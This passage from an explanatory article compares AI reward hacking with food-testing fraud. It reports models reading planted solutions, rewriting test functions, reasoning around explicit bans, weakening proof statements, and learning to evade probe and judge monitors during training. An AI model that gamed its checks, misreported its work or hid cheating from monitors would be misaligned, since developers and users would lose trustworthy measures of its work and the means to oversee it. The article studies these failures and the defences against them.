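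The rates from runs without a warning may overstate the misconduct. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicated that agents should not explore it, but the text they print only describes the files, so reading them wasn't clearly against the rules. In one such run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the solution and offered to start again without it. But the software recorded only this one kind of shortcut, so the agents may have used others.

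Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two other reward-hacking benchmarks. The models cheated on 78% to 100% of ImpossibleBench tasks but on no more than 2% of EvilGenie tasks. GLM-5.2 cheated most often of the four on the planted files and least often on ImpossibleBench. In an earlier benchmark of 21 text games from the same group, *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), a model's behaviour in one setting also didn't predict its behaviour in another. A model's cheating rate therefore means little without a description of the task, the instructions and the available shortcut.

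### Exploit, habit or faulty test?

The clearest evidence of deliberate exploitation comes from the reasoning models write while they work. "Deliberate" here means only that the written reasoning identifies a rule and a way around it. In one of Roth and colleagues' runs, the instructions told GLM-5.2 not to read the folder's contents. After running the solution and test files, it reasoned that the ban covered reading them but perhaps not running them. Gemini received a general warning about unintended solutions, but its reasoning ended by treating the stored solution as a legitimate method.

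Models that learn to cheat on one task can also cheat more on new ones. *Countdown-Code* measured this by training models in a simple environment where they could cheat, then testing them on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 short Python problems. Cheating became more common in every model after training. The rate was highest in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, where 41% of the solutions that passed the visible tests were cheats. Models this small are far weaker than current commercial ones, so the figure may not apply to them. But the experiment compares the same models before and after training, so it is better evidence of what causes the cheating than a survey of finished products.

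Sometimes the test is at fault. OpenAI says that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change, not to cover every acceptable solution. Such a test may require a function name or error message that isn't in the task description, and so reject correct code, as the isotope test rejects genuine manuka honey. The effect could be worse in training than in an exam, because only answers that match the test's arbitrary details earn a reward.

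### Is code that passes its tests fit to use?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared test results with human review in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed 15 of its submissions, four of which had passed the tests, and judged that none was ready to be merged into the projects.

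The agent couldn't see the tests, and METR confirmed that it had not written special code to pass them. The main problem was that the tests measured only whether the code worked. All four passing submissions lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make them usable, about a third of the time the original programmers had taken for the whole job. This resembles milk that passes a protein test but contains too many bacteria.

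Four passing submissions is a very small sample, and METR's staff did not maintain the projects. METR (2026) improved on both points by asking four maintainers of SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each change.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of them. METR allowed for this strictness by dividing each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' maintainer scores were on average 24 percentage points below their test scores.

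Some code was rejected for its style, and some because it didn't fix the problem or broke something else. Only the second kind resembles watered milk that passes a protein test. METR adds that the models had one attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after comments. Better instructions might fix many of the problems.

Failing the tests was much more informative than passing them. Maintainers reviewed failed changes for 27 problems and found an acceptable change for only one of them. In the 2025 study, all 11 submissions that failed the tests also had faults in their core function, compared with one of the four that passed. A test can be good at excluding broken code even when passing it is not enough for approval.

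Newer models also did better on both the tests and maintainer review. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, many changes went from failing the tests to having only code quality as grounds for rejection. METR found some sign that maintainer approval was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, but the estimate is uncertain and shrinks to 4.1 when only the best model at each date is counted. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several generations of models have since replaced.

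### Models of human preference

Developers can't write a software test for whether a letter is polite or a summary is clear, so they show people pairs of answers and ask which is better. They train a reward model to predict these choices and use its predictions as the score. The reward model is itself a proxy, because it learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes mistakes.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when a system pushes the predicted score ever higher in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, an early study of those mistakes. Asking people to judge so many answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They could then raise a small model's score and see how the gold score, which they treated as the true one, changed.

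The simplest way to raise the score is best-of-n selection. The system writes n answers, and the reward model picks the one it rates highest. A larger n moves the chosen answers further from what the system would normally write. Gao and colleagues measured this change by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-n it is

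divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n,

where log is the natural logarithm. They called its square root d and found that

true score = d(α − βd).

The score is relative to the system's ordinary answers, which count as zero. The constant α describes how quickly selection improves the answers at the start, and β how quickly errors in the reward model eat away at the improvement. Both depend on the reward model. To find the peak, we multiply out the formula to get αd − βd². Its slope is α − 2βd, which is zero when

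d = α/(2β).

The true score peaks at α²/(4β) and falls back to its starting value at twice the peak's distance. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which corresponds to about 147 answers.

| Answers to choose from (n) | d | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The reward model's score keeps rising down the table because having more answers to choose from can only raise the highest score. The score is a useful guide to quality until quality peaks, after which choosing from more answers makes the result worse.

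Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then found that it also predicted results for values up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a slightly different curve, d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results.

The fall in the true score suggests that heavy selection finds unusual answers that the reward model badly overrates. If the model's errors were pure noise, as variable as the true quality and unrelated to it, about half of each increase in its score would be real, and the true score would still rise, only more slowly than expected.

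Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the amount of human feedback limits the improvement. In their simplified mathematical model, the largest possible gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of log M and K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. If K is small, the system hasn't yet used all the information in the comparisons. If K is much larger than log M, the comparisons contain too little information to guide further selection, and the system risks exploiting the reward model's errors. More data therefore moves the useful limit outwards, but slowly. If the gain followed the formula exactly, 500 times as many comparisons would raise its ceiling by only about 40%.

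The experiments tested the effect of M with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and reward models with up to 4 billion. The square-root formula explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best true score. Plain log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth. The experiments used the reward only to select or reweight answers that an existing system had written, not to train a system, and they didn't use real human preferences.

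### AI judges with rubrics

A rubric is a list of criteria, such as "the documentation explains every option" or "the conclusion follows from the data". An AI judge checks an answer against each one, and the results add up to a score. Developers can use rubrics to assess qualities that software tests miss, which might close some of the gap that METR found. In 2025 METR called it an important open question how well AI judges could replace automatic tests as a training reward.

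AI judges have worked reasonably well as critics. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), agents tried to answer the research questions of two unpublished papers and repeatedly sent their drafts to AI reviewers. The reviewers raised many of the faults that the unpublished papers' human authors later found in the agents' work, and never recommended acceptance. The human authors also rejected both of the agents' papers. But a reviewer who rejects everything would have reached the same verdicts, so the study can't show whether the AI reviewers would have recognised a good paper. The agents mostly responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

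A METR update from November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), provides less encouraging evidence. Models asked to score philosophical arguments did worse than humans, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If a model used as a judge can't recognise a good argument, training against its scores could reward bad arguments that it scores highly.

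Rubrics can include checks for cheating. *Into the Unknown* (2026) applied a detailed rubric to 135 research submissions, from nine agents working on 15 papers each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed every integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents failed at least one check on every paper. But a failed check doesn't necessarily mean fraud. Fifteen submissions misreported the results of the methods they were comparing against, but only two contained hard-coded results, which is like special-casing a test in software.

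None of these studies trained a system against the judge. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is weak evidence of how well it will score answers that training has pushed towards the kinds it misjudges. Similarly, running a Brix test on a thousand genuine juices can't show how the test handles sugared water.

### Checkable and open-ended work

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. It cites the study by Kirgis and colleagues, which all three researchers co-wrote. In that study, AI agents had six days and $3,000 of AI use to produce each paper. They did all the engineering without help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. The human authors gave one paper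 2 out of 6 and the other 1. A repeat of one project with a different model and software had similar problems.

This is good evidence of a gap, though it comes from two projects, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. It doesn't show that the gap is growing, because the study didn't follow performance over time. In its update, METR also found models weaker at judgement than at coding. Newsroom America reports that the models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Meanwhile, in METR's original measurements, the length of coding and similar tasks that the best models could complete had been doubling about every four months.

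A gap of this kind can arise without reward hacking. Developers can run millions of automatic tests on code, but they can't easily score the choice of a research question, so models get much less practice at it. The high scores on checkable tasks may then be genuine, but it would be a mistake to assume that the same skill extends to work nobody has scored.

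## Which lessons from food testing apply to AI, and which do not?

Blocking a known cheat leaves unknown ones open, and this lesson from food testing applies almost unchanged to AI. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, several remedies for reward hacking shifted the failure instead of removing it, just as banning melamine shifts fraud to other adulterants if buyers keep paying for nitrogen content. Lessons about deterrence apply less well because fines cannot deter a model during training. Developers have an advantage over food inspectors because they can change both the system and its test. Researchers do not seem to have compared reward hacking with food fraud, so each parallel is an inference.

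### What the two have in common

Food tests and AI evaluations both often rely on a measurable stand-in for what they are meant to assess. NIST, the US standards agency, defines cheating on an AI evaluation as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how it is implemented. Adding melamine to milk also fits that definition, because the test was intended to measure protein but measured nitrogen, which melamine contains.

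The other two common features are pressure to raise the score and an easy way to raise it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) built a small example of both in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medium and hard programming puzzles. An answer earned 3 points for passing its tests and 0.5 for compiling. An answer could also redefine the function that ran the tests, so that any code passed. Honest attempts succeeded only about 35% of the time when cheating began to rise sharply, while the redefinition worked on every puzzle. The model learned the trick although nobody had demonstrated it or hinted at it.

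### Does intent matter?

Geng Jinping knew what melamine was for, but training can produce cheating without such knowledge. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes models that found some exploits by chance, received a reward and then used them more. Wong and colleagues' model learned to get past the tests and then the monitors, even though it wrote no reasoning before its answers.

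The contrast is less clear with more capable models. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that models showed awareness that their shortcuts went against users' intentions, and disavowed cheating when asked. That resembles Geng more than a blind process, though a model's statements about its behaviour may not reveal what caused it. Unlike a court, a tester doesn't need to know whether a seller meant to deceive, because melamine raises the nitrogen reading by the same amount either way.

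### Control, retesting and fines

Food inspectors can't directly change how a milk trader behaves, but AI developers can retrain a model, rewrite its checker and examine its internal activity. Developers can also retest easily, whereas nobody can rerun the Chinese milk trade of 2008 with a true-protein test to see what sellers would have added instead. Wong and colleagues repeated every experiment ten times with the training data in a different order, and each coding run produced 256 answers at each of 400 steps, or 102,400 in all.

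But cheap testing also makes exploits easier to find. Honey traders who used laboratories to adjust their mixtures had to pay for every attempt, while a training run can make a hundred thousand attempts and reinforce whatever passes. And a developer's control over the checker is a safeguard only if the developer wants to know the true score. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) warns that benchmark results can stop reflecting real competence when models can exploit the evaluators. A developer that advertises such a result is a little like Sanlu, because an error in the product's favour helps to sell it.

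A fine may change how an AI company behaves, but it changes the model only if the company then retrains it. The nearest equivalent within training is a monitor that looks for cheating and takes points away when it finds some. The arithmetic then resembles the honey seller's. Wong and colleagues calculate that with a monitor that is right 90% of the time, cheating earns 0.8 points on average and an honest attempt about 1.25. The first figure follows if an undetected cheat earns 3.5 points and a detected one keeps only the 0.5 for compiling:

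0.1 × 3.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.8.

With a monitor that is right only 70% of the time, cheating would earn 1.4 points and pay better than honest work.

This may also explain why easier puzzles reduced cheating, with or without a monitor. A model that can solve more of its puzzles gets more reward from honest attempts. Chinese health officials similarly argued in 2010 that a lower protein minimum would discourage farmers from adding melamine.

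### Which variety of Goodhart's law?

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which a measure can stop tracking a goal. The following table applies its definitions to new examples from food and AI.

| Variety | What goes wrong | Food | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure is the goal plus random error, so the highest readings partly reflect luck | The milk with the highest protein reading often owes some of it to measurement error | The answer with the highest score is often one that the reward model overrates |
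| Extremal | Selection reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds | An infrared model built on ordinary powders misjudges an extraordinary one | Heavy selection finds strange answers, and quality falls while the score rises |
| Causal | The person using the measure raises it without improving the goal | A dairy overfeeds its own cows with protein and gets more urea in the milk | Training favours long answers because good ones tended to be long |
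| Adversarial | Someone with different goals exploits the measure | A trader adds melamine | A model rewrites its own tests |

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional form of Goodhart's law with a basketball team chosen by height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is rarely the best. The extremal form is harder to anticipate because the relationship between the measure and the goal can change sharply outside the observed range.

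Melamine fits what Manheim and Garrabrant call the normal cobra effect, a form of adversarial Goodhart's law. The name comes from a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. A regulator rewards a high reading, and someone raises it through another cause that the regulator ignored because it was constant or unobserved. In milk, that cause is non-protein nitrogen, which is low and fairly steady until someone adds melamine. A honey trader who has several mixtures tested and ships the cheapest one that passes is closer to their non-causal cobra effect, which works through selection.

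Reward hacking is harder to classify because the category depends on whether the model counts as an agent. If it does, rewriting its tests is a cobra effect, because the reward encourages it to raise the score in a way the developers overlooked. If the model is only a product of the developers' own optimisation, the same act is causal, like a teacher changing pupils' marks.

Gao and colleagues used these categories in 2022. They thought the models in their experiments were too weak to manipulate a reward model actively, and warned that their formulas might fail once models were able to do so. Wong and colleagues' model learned to evade its monitors with only about 4 billion parameters, so behaviour that looks adversarial doesn't require a very capable model.

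### Repairing a known exploit

The simplest remedy is to close the loophole. When Wong and colleagues trained the model without letting it redefine the test function, it became much better at solving the puzzles. This remedy works if developers know about the loophole and the model can't find another.

*Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes a reward that targeted known violations of the required answer format and lowered their overall rate. But the study measured the same kinds of violation, so the drop can't show whether the models found new ones, just as a negative test for melamine doesn't rule out urea.

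Closing a loophole may also make the remaining cheating worse. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports evidence that models may cheat more severely when stuck or blocked from easier routes. Food fraud changed similarly when sellers switched from maize syrup to rice syrup.

### Penalising what a monitor detects

Wong and colleagues monitored the model with either a probe (a small classifier that read the model's internal activity) or a much larger language model that judged its answers. Most runs with each monitor still ended in cheating.

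With the judge in place, the cheats became better presented. The share of cheats followed by a block of explanation rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Each feature was only weakly linked to the judge's mistakes, so these features may explain only some of the cheats it missed.

When the model was trained with penalties from the probe, it first learned cheats that the probe already missed. Later, its internal activity changed so that the probe gave the same text lower scores than it would have before training. The penalties had led to cheating that the monitor couldn't detect, much as marker tests led syrup makers to purify the markers out of their syrup.

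An artificial monitor shows why this happened. Wong and colleagues built it by taking the correct labels and making a fixed share of them wrong at random. Even with 10% or 30% of the labels wrong, it controlled cheating at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A model can learn the pattern in a real monitor's errors because the monitor makes the same mistake every time, but random errors have no pattern to learn. A monitor's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work during training.

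Training the probe on cheats from three earlier runs suppressed cheating, both when the researchers repeated those runs and in seven runs with the data in a new order. But in those seven runs, the model's internal activity still shifted away from what the probe could detect.

In two other settings, medical chat and short biographies, better-designed monitors reduced cheating, sometimes to its level before training. Monitoring can therefore remove a failure instead of shifting it elsewhere, although this evidence comes from one small model.

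### Held-out tests, other judges and human readers

Held-out tests exposed the lookup-table compiler in *SpecBench*, but they helped less in *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark in which agents can hard-code answers or edit the test files. *EvilGenie* checked three detection methods against human review. An AI judge worked very well in clear cases, while held-out tests brought only minimal improvement, possibly because honest code can also fail them.

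Some cheats also give correct results. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* describes this problem in GSO, a benchmark that asks models to make real programs run faster. Up to 30% of a model's attempts were cheats that the correctness tests did not catch, so GSO's developers added an AI detector with a rubric. The second check helps because it detects a different fault, just as a freezing-point test catches added water that a protein test misses.

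Neither benchmark involved training a model against its judge, so their results show how to detect cheating but not whether the judges would stay accurate during such training. Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges lost less accuracy as training went on. Letting the judge reason before answering improved one model's accuracy and reduced another's. Their results with random errors suggest that using several judges would help mainly if they made different mistakes.

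People can't read every answer, but a small random sample is enough to reveal a common exploit. If 1% of answers use it, the chance that 300 random answers include at least one is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ = 95%.

That is only 0.3% of the answers in one of Wong and colleagues' coding runs. Once a reader recognises the exploit, software can search the rest of the run for it, while an inspector who finds melamine in one truck still has to sample the next. But reading answers doesn't change the model until someone acts on what they find. A hurried reader may also miss a cheat that comes with a convincing explanation, as the AI judge did.

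### Changing the training instructions

In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction during training that asks for or permits the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model. They hope the model will learn to behave that way only when given the instruction.

*Countdown-Code* reports the clearest positive result. With such an instruction, two small models cheated on nearly every task in training, but they almost never cheated without it. The cheating had become dependent on a prompt instead of disappearing.

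Inoculation was less successful in other experiments. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) reports average cheating rates of 23% to 45% with it, depending on the prompt, with wide variation. Without any remedy, the rate reached about 50% under the prompt used in training. The paper's own method, a form of regularisation, suppressed cheating even under that prompt.

*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) also says the protection is partial in reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic used the technique in training Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. It cites work by Ward and colleagues in which statements worded like the training instruction triggered misbehaviour even when they meant the opposite. If that happens in released models, a user could trigger the hidden behaviour by telling the model not to cheat.

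Food testing has no equivalent, because a dairy that let its suppliers add melamine on certain days could not expect this to make them honest on the others.

### Machine-checked proof

Formal verification is the strongest counterexample to the idea that every checkable score encourages cheating. Someone writes a precise statement about a program, such as "this never crashes", and a person or an AI writes a proof. A program called a kernel checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, because the kernel will reject an invalid proof and make the AI try again. The kernel is short and has itself been verified, so getting a false proof past it is close to impossible.

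In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem used this method on a large scale. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to find failures. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude turned 239 of these tests into proofs. Each proof shows that the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check, for any input under 64 megabytes.

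OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the proofs total about 180 million lines and that the work exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed.

A proof that a program is correct for every input rules out special-casing. Nobody could prove this of the earlier leap-year program, which returns "true" only for 2024 and so gives wrong answers for other leap years. However, someone could prove that the program never crashes, because that doesn't depend on whether its answers are right.

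Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with bugs of this kind, in which software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect, so the 239 proofs leave out many faults that users care about. The proofs also assume a simplified computer that runs one thread at a time, and they don't cover hardware faults.

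The choice of which statement to prove creates a new opportunity to cheat. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) point out that an AI rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement. In their example, an AI had to translate a deliberately wrong step into formal language: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The AI specified that x was a natural number, but no natural number makes 3ˣ equal 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

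Tolmach and Klaus also cite a system in which 89.5% of the formal statements compiled but only 60.5% faithfully expressed the original meaning. They work for a verification company, which gives them a commercial reason to stress this problem, but the example is easy to check.

Developers can reduce the risk by not letting the AI that writes the proof choose what to prove. Anthropic took its statements from existing fuzz tests, so Claude could not substitute easier ones. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent with human guidance to write statements about the code of the messaging app Signal, and accepted proofs only if Lean's kernel checked them against the approved statements. The 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, including a description of how the processor works. That is much less to review than the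 proof itself, but it is still a lot.

Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports a similar division of work. Most of the human effort went into the statements and definitions, which needed dozens of rounds of review. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, argues that people should name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". Naming what was measured would also have helped milk buyers, who saw a protein figure when the laboratory had measured only nitrogen.

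Proof therefore works best where people can write down exactly what they want, such as the absence of memory errors or the secrecy of a message. Keles doubts that any formula could define a good user interface. The maintainers who reviewed AI-written code for METR rejected some of it for its style, and a kernel can't check style until someone defines good style precisely enough for a proof.
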